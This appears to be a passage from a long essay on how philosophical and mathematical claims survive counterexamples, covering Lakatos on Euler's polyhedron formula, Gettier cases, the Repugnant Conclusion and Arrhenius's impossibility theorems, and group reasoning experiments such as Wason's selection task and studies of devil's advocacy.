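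Lakatos's teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample refutes and making that step a condition of the theorem. The frame refutes step 1, so the teacher restricts the formula to polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. A pupil then puts a small cube in the middle of the top of a larger one and treats the two as a single solid. This solid meets the new condition, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Step 2 fails because the top of the larger cube is now a square ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it into two faces. The teacher therefore adds the condition that no face has a hole. His theorem covers the L-shaped block, and its conditions show which steps of the proof fail for the other solids.

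In Currie's analysis of the method, a proof must have a hidden premise if a counterexample refutes the theorem but none of the stated premises. The hidden premise then becomes a further condition. This lets defenders resort to monster-barring. One pupil proposes a cylinder, which has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, giving 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Another replies that the proof had always assumed that diagonals could divide every face into triangles. The first pupil accuses him of inventing this assumption to exclude the cylinder, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle what the proof had "always" assumed.

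### Stretching a concept

Delta complains that his critics are widening the concept of a polyhedron, and denies that he is narrowing it. Lakatos calls such widening concept-stretching. Critics who stretch a term can find counterexamples to a claim that was true of everything its author had in mind.

The complaint that these counterexamples stretch the word "polyhedron" is weak against the solid with a cavity and the frame. Both fit Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 definition of a polyhedron as any solid bounded by plane faces, and Euler's definition was similar. The complaint is stronger against the small stellated dodecahedron, which is a counterexample only if faces may pass through one another, and stronger still against the cylinder, whose side is curved. A counterexample that relies on a stretched term does not show that the original claim was false. It can still lead people to ask what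 the claim would look like for the wider class, and mathematicians found a good answer to that question.

### The general formula

Lhuilier did more than list exceptions. He also worked out how they change the total, and he usually gets the credit for the general formula. For a polyhedron whose surface is in one piece, with *g* tunnels through it and no holes in its faces, it is:

**V − E + F = 2 − 2g**

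The picture frame shows why each tunnel lowers the total by 2. Start with a square slab whose front and back each consist of a small square surrounded by four other faces. The slab has no tunnel, and its total is 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. Now cut out the two small squares and line the tunnel between them with four rectangles. This removes two faces and adds four faces and four edges, so the total falls to 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

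The cube with a cavity has two separate surfaces, and each contributes 2. The formula also covers the small stellated dodecahedron. If we treat each of its star-shaped faces as a pentagon whose sides cross, the twelve pentagons form a surface with *g* = 4, and 2 − 2*g* = −6.

With this formula, it no longer matters whether a picture frame is "really" a polyhedron. Euler's formula is the case where *g* is 0. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) observes that having a total of 2 did turn out to mark off a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. The general formula also predicts the totals for solids that nobody had used as counterexamples. A block with two tunnels should have a total of −2, and anyone can check this by counting, provided they first divide any ring-shaped faces.

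### Doubts about Lakatos's account

Lakatos called his dialogue a "distilled" history, and it changes the order of events. The pupils in the dialogue hear the proof before anyone mentions the small stellated dodecahedron, although Poinsot's paper came out before Cauchy's proof. The philosopher Philip Kitcher reports that historians objected to Lakatos putting a rational reconstruction in the text and the actual history in the footnotes.

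In *Proofs and Research Programmes*, Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025) introduce a volume for Lakatos's centenary that includes Kitcher's essay. They treat it as an open question whether the polyhedron formula is typical of mathematics. Unlike most theorems, the formula can be tested by counting, almost as if it were a claim in physics. Kitcher thinks that Lakatos asked the right question about how mathematics grows but did not answer it. Some of the largest advances that Kitcher describes did not begin with a counterexample. François Viète's algebraic notation of 1591 made it possible to write down general solutions to equations, and in 1637 Descartes used algebra to solve whole families of geometrical problems at once. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* also casts doubt on the idea that proofs and refutations are what changes mathematicians' concepts.

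These criticisms concern how mathematics advances. The four replies are still a useful description of what defenders do when they meet a counterexample, and defenders in philosophy do much the same.

### Gettier's case and three repairs

In 1963, the year Lakatos's first instalment appeared, Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* says that the definition's own attackers first stated it, in the twentieth century, and calls the common claim that philosophers had accepted it since antiquity a "convenient fiction". So although Gettier's objection was quick and effective, it did not overturn a view that had withstood two thousand years of criticism.

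In one case in Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the president of a company has assured Smith that Jones will get a certain job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that it is true.

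In the same year, Michael Clark proposed a repair, roughly that knowledge must not rest on any false belief. Smith's belief rests on the false belief that Jones will get the job, so it isn't knowledge. Roderick Chisholm then described a man who mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but out of his sight. He does not seem to infer his belief from anything false, since he simply believes what he seems to see, but he still doesn't know it.

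In 1967 Alvin Goldman suggested that someone knows a fact only if that fact helps cause their belief in a suitable way. The hidden sheep played no part in causing the man's belief, so on this view he does not know. Goldman published a counterexample in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a district full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. This verdict is less widely shared than the one about Smith.

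Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal deals with Henry by requiring, roughly, that he would not have believed there was a barn if there hadn't been one. Henry fails this condition because a fake might easily have stood there instead and fooled him. Saul Kripke objected with a variation in which the real barn is red and no fake could be red. Henry would not have believed there was a red barn if there hadn't been one, so he meets the condition for knowing that there is a red barn, but he still fails the condition for knowing that there is a barn. Nozick had already accepted that people can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it, so he could accept this result, but few others wanted to.

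### Telling improvement from evasion

A revised claim is an improvement if it explains why the counterexample arose and adds something new that could turn out to be false. A revision that only excludes the counterexample is an evasion. Merely restricting Euler's formula to solids without tunnels or cavities is an evasion because it does not explain why tunnels or cavities should matter. The teacher's theorem was an improvement because it traced each failure to a step in the proof, and the general formula was a greater improvement because it also gave the right total for the frame.

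The definition of knowledge also has an evasive repair. A philosopher could say that knowledge is justified true belief except in cases like Gettier's. No example could refute that definition, just as no example could refute Euler's formula if a polyhedron were defined as anything for which V − E + F = 2.

A more tempting repair is to add that the belief must not be true by luck, but this condition predicts very little until someone says, without relying on verdicts about particular cases, which kinds of luck rule out knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers, beginning with Russell in 1912, who hold that a luckily true belief is not knowledge. The condition seems to explain what is wrong with Smith's belief. But Smith was also lucky to be able to count Jones's coins, and that kind of luck does not rule out knowledge.

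Van Inwagen's redefinition of his operator does fairly well on the test. It explains the coin case by separating what people can ensure from what they might bring about. It also led to Hausmann's derivation of rule beta, which critics can check.

Clark, Goldman and Nozick also pass the test, because each explained the case before him and risked refutation by cases nobody had yet described. Critics did find such cases, so passing the test doesn't make a revised claim true. The teacher's theorem has a proof, but the three men's conditions for knowledge rested only on philosophers' judgments about examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers now doubt that knowledge can be analysed at all.

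## The Repugnant Conclusion and philosophers who accept it

Clark, Goldman and Nozick answered counterexamples by changing the definition of knowledge. Philosophers can also keep a theory as it is and accept the consequence that critics find absurd. Some do this in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit objected to what this implies for very large populations. Suppose a life at welfare level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is superb. Population A has ten billion people at level 100, for a total of one trillion. Population Z has more than a trillion people at level 1, so its total is larger and the theory ranks it above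 A. The same is true however large and happy A is, as long as Z is large enough.

Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he compares Z's total to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, including non-utilitarian theories.

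### What a valid objection proves

The objection to total utilitarianism is a short deductive argument:

1. If total utilitarianism is true, some population like Z is better than A.
2. No population like Z is better than A.
3. So total utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, but its second premise rests on intuition. A defender of total utilitarianism can keep the first premise and argue instead that the theory is true, so some population like Z is better than A and the intuition is mistaken. Logic shows only that the theory and the intuition cannot both be true.

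Which of them someone should give up depends on how confident they were in each. Suppose that Anna and Ben have not yet noticed the conflict, and both give the theory a probability of 0.8. Anna gives the intuition a probability of 0.95, while Ben gives it 0.6. Both treat the two questions as independent. When they learn that the theory and the intuition cannot both be true, they rule out that combination and rescale the rest. If *t* and *i* are the starting probabilities of the theory and the intuition, the theory's new probability is

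**t(1 − i) / (1 − ti)**

| | Theory before | Intuition before | Theory after | Intuition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Anna should now reject the theory and Ben should reject the intuition, although both have followed the same rule. Each keeps the one they trusted more at the start, but Ben's confidence in the theory still falls from 0.8 to 0.62.

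As long as some philosophers start with Ben's level of confidence in the intuition, total utilitarianism will have defenders. Such philosophers could easily exist whether or not the theory is true, so its survival is weak evidence of its truth. It is more useful to ask whether Anna's or Ben's level of confidence is justified.

### Reasons for accepting the conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the conclusion is true, and his main argument does not assume total utilitarianism. He compares three worlds:

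| World | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A if it is an improvement to make everyone better off and add people whose lives are worth living. Z is better than A+ if it is an improvement to raise the same people's total and average welfare and share it more equally. If both hold and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Opponents usually attack the first step. Huemer replies that everyone who would exist in either world would prefer A+ out of self-interest, including the 99 million added people, who would rather have a life at level 1 than none.

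He also gives reasons to distrust the intuition that Z is worse. People may be asking themselves which world they would prefer to live in. They cannot picture the difference between a million people and a billion, and they underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after being folded in half fifty times, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. They may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad one.

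Parfit answers the point about large numbers by saying that people who cannot imagine them still understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. That shows that the belief makes sense, but a feeling that is almost the same for a million as for a billion is poor evidence for it. However, while anyone can check the guess about the paper by multiplying, checking a judgment about Z that way assumes that the value of lives adds up, which is in dispute. Huemer's list therefore gives some reason to lower one's confidence in the intuition but does not show by how much.

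Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, also accepts the conclusion and argues that the repugnance depends on how people fill in the details. In one of his versions, A is ten billion blue whales, each accumulating 1,000 units of happiness over eighty years of contented feeding. Z is a vast number of ordinary people whose joys just outweigh their anxieties and griefs. He doubts that A still seems obviously better.

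The example weakens the claim that the conclusion is repugnant in every form, but it gives little support to the conclusion itself. The conclusion says that for every possible A there is some better Z, so, as Tännsjö concedes, a single A that no Z could beat would make it false. His defence must therefore also cover the version Parfit found hardest to accept, in which the people in A have the best things in life and those in Z have little more than muzak and potatoes. Tännsjö also thinks that people who agree with him that Z is better have probably derived this from a theory, in which case their judgment is not evidence for the theory.

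### Arrhenius's theorem

If another theory avoided the Repugnant Conclusion at no cost, accepting it would be hard to justify. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that certain sets of plausible conditions on a ranking of populations are inconsistent. Arrhenius (2003), in *The very repugnant conclusion*, uses five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
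2. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
3. Lowering one better-off person slightly does not make things worse if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
4. A slight loss for one person does not make things worse if it lifts enough others from lives barely worth living to very good ones.
5. The ranking avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This says that for any population of very happy people and any number of people in torment, there is a better population consisting of those tormented people and enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

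The proof links populations in a chain, as Huemer's argument does. At each step, one of the first four conditions implies that the next population is at least as good, and the chain ends in a result that the fifth condition rules out. The fourth condition introduces suffering because it permits slight losses from which many other people gain, and enough of these losses can turn a good life into torment.

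Total utilitarianism satisfies the first four conditions and violates the fifth. Ten billion people at −100 and 2.1 trillion people at 1 have a total welfare of 1.1 trillion, more than the one trillion of Parfit's ten billion happy people.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, violates the second condition because the average falls from 100 in Huemer's A to 2 in A+. It can also favour adding someone whose life is bad over adding people whose lives are good. If 100 people live at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 98.9, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to about 95.5.

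Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level, such as 10, and subtract value for any life below that level. On this view, a million people at −100 contribute −110 million and 13 million people at 1 contribute −117 million, so the world of slightly good lives is worse than the world of torment.

Parfit hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that enough people with very good lives are better than any number of people with much less good ones. Critics object that lives vary by small degrees, so there seems to be no point at which extra people stop making up for a slight loss of quality. Parfit replied that many such comparisons are imprecise, so at some steps down in quality, neither population is better. But he admitted that his view may seem implausibly extreme, because it gives each extra life undiminished value but denies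 that any number of them could outweigh the better lives.

A philosopher who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion still faces these theorems. Arrhenius's later chapter *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a logically weaker one and still derives a contradiction. Other mathematically trained philosophers can check such proofs. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter versions and corrects an apparent problem in one of them.

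The assumptions are harder to settle. The theorems assume, for example, that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one. Someone who denies this can reject a step of the proof or one of the conditions, depending on the theorem.

A commenter on Daily Nous' *How Philosophers Respond to Objections* distinguishes biting the bullet from replying that an objection is "everybody's problem". An objection that counts equally against every theory leaves the theories' relative odds unchanged. But Arrhenius's theorem shows only that every theory has some unwelcome implication. These implications differ, so people still have to compare them.

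### The joint statement of 2021

In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö. They agree that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the conclusion, and that its other features matter and may be decisive. They also agree that many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. They take no joint position on whether the conclusion is true.

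The signatories give different reasons, and some reject others' reasons. Some distrust the intuition, while others think the phrase "a life worth living" may be too unclear for anyone to assess the conclusion. The signatories also quote a late paper in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake because "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

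In an online discussion, critics complained that the statement contains little new argument and appeals to the authority of its signatories. One asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people would not sign the opposite. Spears (2021), the statement's corresponding author, replied that it takes a substantive position on population ethics and that joint statements are common in other fields.

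The critics are right that the list of signatories cannot show how opinion in the field is divided, since it includes only people who agreed. The statement does show that a substantial group of specialists no longer treats the Repugnant Conclusion as fatal to a theory. But the statement is little evidence that the conclusion is true, because several signatories doubt it or think it has no clear meaning.

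### Refutation and price

The American philosopher David Lewis thought most philosophical disputes end this way. In 1983 he wrote that philosophical theories are never, or hardly ever, refuted conclusively, though Gödel and Gettier may have done it. On his view, a theory survives its refutation if its defenders accept the unwelcome consequences, and philosophers' arguments establish how unwelcome those consequences are. The unwelcome consequences of total utilitarianism include the Repugnant Conclusion, and someone who finds every alternative theory harder to accept may reasonably accept that conclusion.

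Ballantyne rejects defining a knockdown argument as one that all experts accept, since experts can share a bias and some may never have heard the argument. He proposes instead that an argument is knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises.

By this definition, Parfit's objection could be a knockdown argument even though Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, because Huemer might be irrational. But the objection is knockdown only if nobody who understands it could rationally have as little confidence in the intuition as Ben does, and Huemer's arguments make that hard to believe.

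Ballantyne doubts that philosophy is special in this respect. Astronomers have established that the earth rotates, which entails that things move, and Zeno's paradoxes challenge that claim. He reasons that if the astronomers' argument is knockdown, so is an argument from its conclusion to the claim that things move. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts knockdown arguments in other fields but not in philosophy. It does not help with Parfit's objection, because no established fact in another field settles whether Z is better than A.

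### Adding up the costs

An accepted consequence counts against a theory to the extent that people have independent reason to think the consequence false. Ben should therefore lower his confidence in total utilitarianism even though he still believes it. The objection is weaker if an independent argument supports the consequence, as Huemer's does, or if the intuition against it comes from a bias, but not merely because the theory's defenders have got used to the consequence. Defenders who use the theory to discredit the intuition cannot then cite the intuition's weakness as support for the theory.

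If one theory has all the drawbacks of another and one more, and no extra advantages, it is worse. Otherwise, philosophers need some way to weigh different drawbacks against each other. A single person can use probability to do this. Suppose someone starts with equal odds for two theories and thinks that each of two independent drawbacks halves the odds of the first theory, while a single drawback cuts the odds of the second to a fifth. The first theory then keeps a quarter of its odds and comes out ahead. Another person, who agrees about the first theory but thinks the second theory's drawback cuts its odds only to a third, should prefer the second theory.

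The number of objections to a theory is therefore a poor guide to how strong the case against it is, especially if the objections overlap. The Repugnant Conclusion and the Very Repugnant Conclusion are partly the same objection, because both depend on letting many slightly good lives outweigh something much more important. Someone who treats them as two entirely separate objections counts the shared part twice.

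Even when people express their views as probabilities, their figures can differ. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, suggests that people disagree about whether population ethics has a satisfactory answer mainly because their intuitions and background ideas differ. For instance, they disagree about whether one person's happiness can compensate for another's suffering.

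Exact comparisons may not always be possible. Parfit's examples include the relative simplicity of two scientific theories and the choice between careers. Being a doctor may be neither better nor worse than being a fairly successful writer, and this may still be true if the writer were slightly more successful, although that would be a better writing career. If theories compare in the same way, a small improvement in one theory need not make it better than its rival. Rational people can then defend incompatible theories after everyone has examined the same objections, even though at least one of the theories is false.

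## The four-card problem solved alone and in groups

Nobody can check whether debate about the Repugnant Conclusion has moved people towards the truth, because neither side can prove its answer to the other. Psychologists can make this check with puzzles that have known answers, such as the selection task, which the English psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Most people who try it alone get it wrong, but most small groups get it right.

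### A, K, 4 and 7

Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards does someone have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

Most people choose A and 4, or only A. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The 4 cannot break the rule, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number.

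A common explanation of the mistake is that people pick the cards the rule mentions. Some may think the rule also means that every even number has a vowel behind it, but then they would need to turn over all four cards, and few people do. In interviews that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1970, some people saw a vowel on the back of the 7, agreed that it broke the rule, and still denied that they had needed to turn that card over. People do much better with familiar rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and nearly three-quarters of their students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

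Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing A and 4 is sensible for someone who thinks the rule applies to a large population of cards in which vowels and even numbers are rare. Someone testing whether all ravens are black, for instance, learns little by checking whether things that aren't black are ravens. But Wason's question concerned only the four cards, and for those the answer is A and 7.

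### Groups do better

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 American college students. Of the 32 who only worked alone, 9% chose the correct cards, A and 7. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six. Seven of the ten groups that began by discussing it together found the answer, as did eight of the ten groups whose members had first tried it alone.

If a group always adopts the correct answer when at least one member already has it, a group of *n* people succeeds with probability

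**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

where *p* is the probability that one person working alone is right. With *p* at 9%, about 40% of groups of this size should succeed, but 75% did. Some groups may therefore have worked out an answer that no member had at the start. The sample is too small to be sure, because if the true rate for individuals was 20%, the formula gives about 70%.

Hugo Mercier and others later found a similar benefit in Japan. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, describes six studies that asked people to solve the selection task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most of them, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

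### Arguments or confidence

Groups might succeed because members with the right answer explain it well, or merely because those members sound more certain. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations using other problems. In one of them, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though most people say it cannot be determined. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

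In an online experiment, each participant answered this problem and then read one short argument against their answer that gave no sign of how confident its author was. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem changed their minds, but 65 of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer did. Within that group, more confident people were no less likely to change their minds. When the researchers altered the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, the same argument persuaded only one of 26 people, so people were responding to its logic and not just its wording.

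These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for surviving one good argument. Every correct answer survived, and 61% of the wrong ones did, so the ratio is 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6. Survival would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 0.2 to only about 0.29.

Discussion was a much more severe test. Trouche and colleagues also gave the problem to 25 groups of Swiss students and analysed 22. In 11 of these groups, at least one member had solved the problem alone, and all 11 adopted the correct answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Three of the other 11 groups solved it together. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved new problems of this kind alone, compared with 22% who had solved the original alone, so some had learned the reasoning and not just the answer.

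One of the groups left out of the analysis also had a member who had found the correct answer, but the group settled on "cannot be determined", arguing that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried. Its members understood the logic but disputed the meaning of a term, much as Lakatos's pupils did with "polyhedron".

Confidence mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues report a 1997 study in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, write that few researchers had directly observed groups solving problems, so it was unclear how often correct members show the others how to reach the solution.

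Even people who have solved a problem properly can fail to convince their group. Trouche and colleagues asked French ten-year-olds about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children say €10. Of the 13 groups in which a child had solved the problem alone, only eight adopted the correct answer. The researchers suggest that children could do the sum but could not explain why the reasoning behind €10 is wrong. Aristotle likewise thought that solving a fallacy required identifying its fault, not just showing that its conclusion was false.

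### Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what a group needs if a correct answer is to be demonstrable:

1. The members share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, for solving the problem.
2. They have enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who have not solved the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
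4. A member who has the solution is able and willing to demonstrate it, and has the time.

A problem is demonstrable if someone with the correct answer can show those who got it wrong that it is correct. It is judgmental if no answer can be shown correct by standards the participants share. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, treat these as the ends of a scale, with algebra near the demonstrable end and jury verdicts near the judgmental end. A problem's place on the scale also depends on who is trying to solve it. Business researcher Nate Meikle points out that people at work may care more about pleasing their boss than about getting the right answer (quoted in University of Kansas, *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, 2022).

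On obviously demonstrable problems, such as algebra, groups tend to need only one member with the right answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On vocabulary and general knowledge, a correct member usually needs the support of another, which is called "truth-supported wins". Someone who knows what a rare word means often cannot prove it, but a second person who remembers the same meaning makes the claim more credible. On problems that call for judgment, the majority usually wins. The table shows how often a group of five would be right under each pattern, assuming that the problem has a correct answer and the members start with independent answers.

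| Chance that one person is right alone | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |

Majority rule improves on individual judgment when most people start out right, and worsens it when most start out wrong. A single critic who sees a flaw everyone else has missed will prevail only under a "truth wins" process, in which the group adopts the correct answer if even one member has it.

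For some problems, it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. In an experiment that Laughlin used for many years, the experimenter thinks of a rule for playing cards, such as "diamonds", and puts down a card that fits it, such as the four of diamonds. A group that guesses "fours" might test its guess with the four of spades. When the experimenter says that this card does not fit, "fours" is refuted, but many other rules are still possible. According to Levine and Smith, groups often choose among the remaining rules by counting how many members support each one. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups rejected implausible hypotheses as well as the best individual did, but were only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one.

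### Facts, verdicts and values

Most of these experiments used groups of no more than six. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising but correct answer also spread through larger groups when people could talk, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers. Most members had the correct answer in three of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards.

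Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, put three kinds of question to 1,958 visitors to science festivals in France, in 33 groups averaging about 60 people. They thought alone for five minutes and then talked to their neighbours for ten. On logical and mathematical problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the majority's answer. On factual questions, such as how many goals teams scored in the 2010 football World Cup, it improved individual estimates, and the group's average either improved or stayed about the same. The researchers also asked how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. They expected discussion to have no systematic effect on such ethical questions and used them as a control. No change in these answers could have been scored as an improvement.

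Breaking a factual estimate into steps that other people can check makes it partly demonstrable. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes experiments in which groups that worked this way made somewhat better estimates than other groups. Individuals who used the method alone did not improve as much.

On judgmental questions, a faction's size matters for reasons that have little to do with truth. Levine and Smith mention that a larger faction has more arguments and more speaking time, can reward or punish other members socially, and makes the minority feel insecure. Majorities also have some influence on questions that have correct answers. Collins's *Group deliberation* reports a 1938 experiment in which groups whose majority knew the answer got it right 79% of the time, so a mistaken minority sometimes prevailed.

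Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, and six facts favour Ann while four favour Bill. All three know the four facts about Bill, but each knows only two of the facts about Ann, with no overlap. Each therefore starts out preferring Bill, although together they have more reasons to choose Ann. If each mentions one fact at random, any given fact about Bill has a 42% chance of coming up, and any given fact about Ann only 17%. Levine and Smith report plenty of evidence that real groups make poor decisions in such cases, though they do better if they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer.

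Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already lean. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that discussion in small groups strengthened French students' average liking for President de Gaulle and their dislike of Americans. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder mostly became more liberal and groups from conservative Colorado Springs mostly became more conservative, so discussion cannot have moved both towards the truth.

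Polarisation can be rational. If five people each have a different good reason for a view, all of them should become more confident once they have heard all five reasons. But people also become more confident when the reasons they hear are one-sided because nobody in the room disagrees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when people share an aim but disagree about something. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) uses simulations to show that agreement is a sign of accuracy under a wide range of conditions, provided that people's estimates are independent and unbiased. Philosophers who learned the subject from the same teachers and have discussed an argument for years do not meet that requirement.

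### Inferences and premises

Spotting an invalid inference comes close to meeting all four conditions. Philosophers mostly share a basic logic, and they need only the argument itself to work out whether its conclusion follows. Someone who has a counterexample can usually describe it briefly, and others can recognise that it works, as van Inwagen did with the coin. But the conditions concern what happens after someone has found the answer, and finding it can take years. Rule beta had been in print for 13 years before McKay and Johnson published their counterexample. Philosophers may also lack a shared system of concepts when an inference depends on a disputed term. Van Inwagen's new definition of his operator, for example, changed which inferences were valid.

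Deciding whether a philosophical premise is true often meets none of the conditions in full. One example is the premise that no enormous population of people with lives barely worth living is better than Parfit's ten billion happy people. Philosophers have no shared method for weighing that intuition against Huemer's argument, and no information from which the answer follows by standards they all accept. Someone who is right may be willing to explain why but cannot demonstrate it, and the others have no agreed way to recognise the answer as correct. Premises about the physical world can come closer to meeting the conditions. For example, physicists eventually had the concepts and measurements to test Kant's assumption that space must be Euclidean.

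This difference limits what survival can show about a whole argument. Suppose an argument has a 0.5 chance of being valid and, independently, a 0.4 chance of having true premises. Its chance of being sound is then 0.2. If critics catch every invalid inference but cannot tell true premises from false ones, an argument that survives them has a 0.4 chance of being sound. Adding more critics of the same kind cannot raise that chance, although they may become more confident about the premises by talking to each other.

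## Rival theories of consciousness in an agreed joint test

Discussion helps a group most when its members disagree, so some groups that lack a dissenter appoint one. In devil's advocacy, a member argues against the favoured proposal whether or not they believe the objections, much like the Nyāya debater who attacks a thesis without defending one. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also defends a counterproposal. The name "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 to 1983 had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood.

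### Appointed critics and sincere ones

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, on these techniques. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that in past research both techniques also improved group performance more than did expert advice without organised conflict.

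The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an appointed critic does as much good as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and believed they were discussing by computer how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. They each read scripted messages from three supposed colleagues, two of whom always agreed with them. The third also agreed, argued for a high sum out of conviction, or made the same arguments as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

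Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate fails only because nobody knows what she believes. Groups discussed a management problem, and an accomplice typed identical objections in every condition. In one she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she played devil's advocate, and the group knew that she believed her arguments, knew that she did not, or did not know what she believed. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more and better solutions. The devil's advocate did not have this effect even when everyone knew that she believed her arguments.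 Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot persuade her to change her position.

Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's, since an appointed critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. But her experiments measured what people thought and how many solutions they proposed, not whether they came closer to a correct answer. A critic's sincerity can affect how seriously the defenders take an objection, but it does not make the objection stronger.

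### Linda and the word "and"

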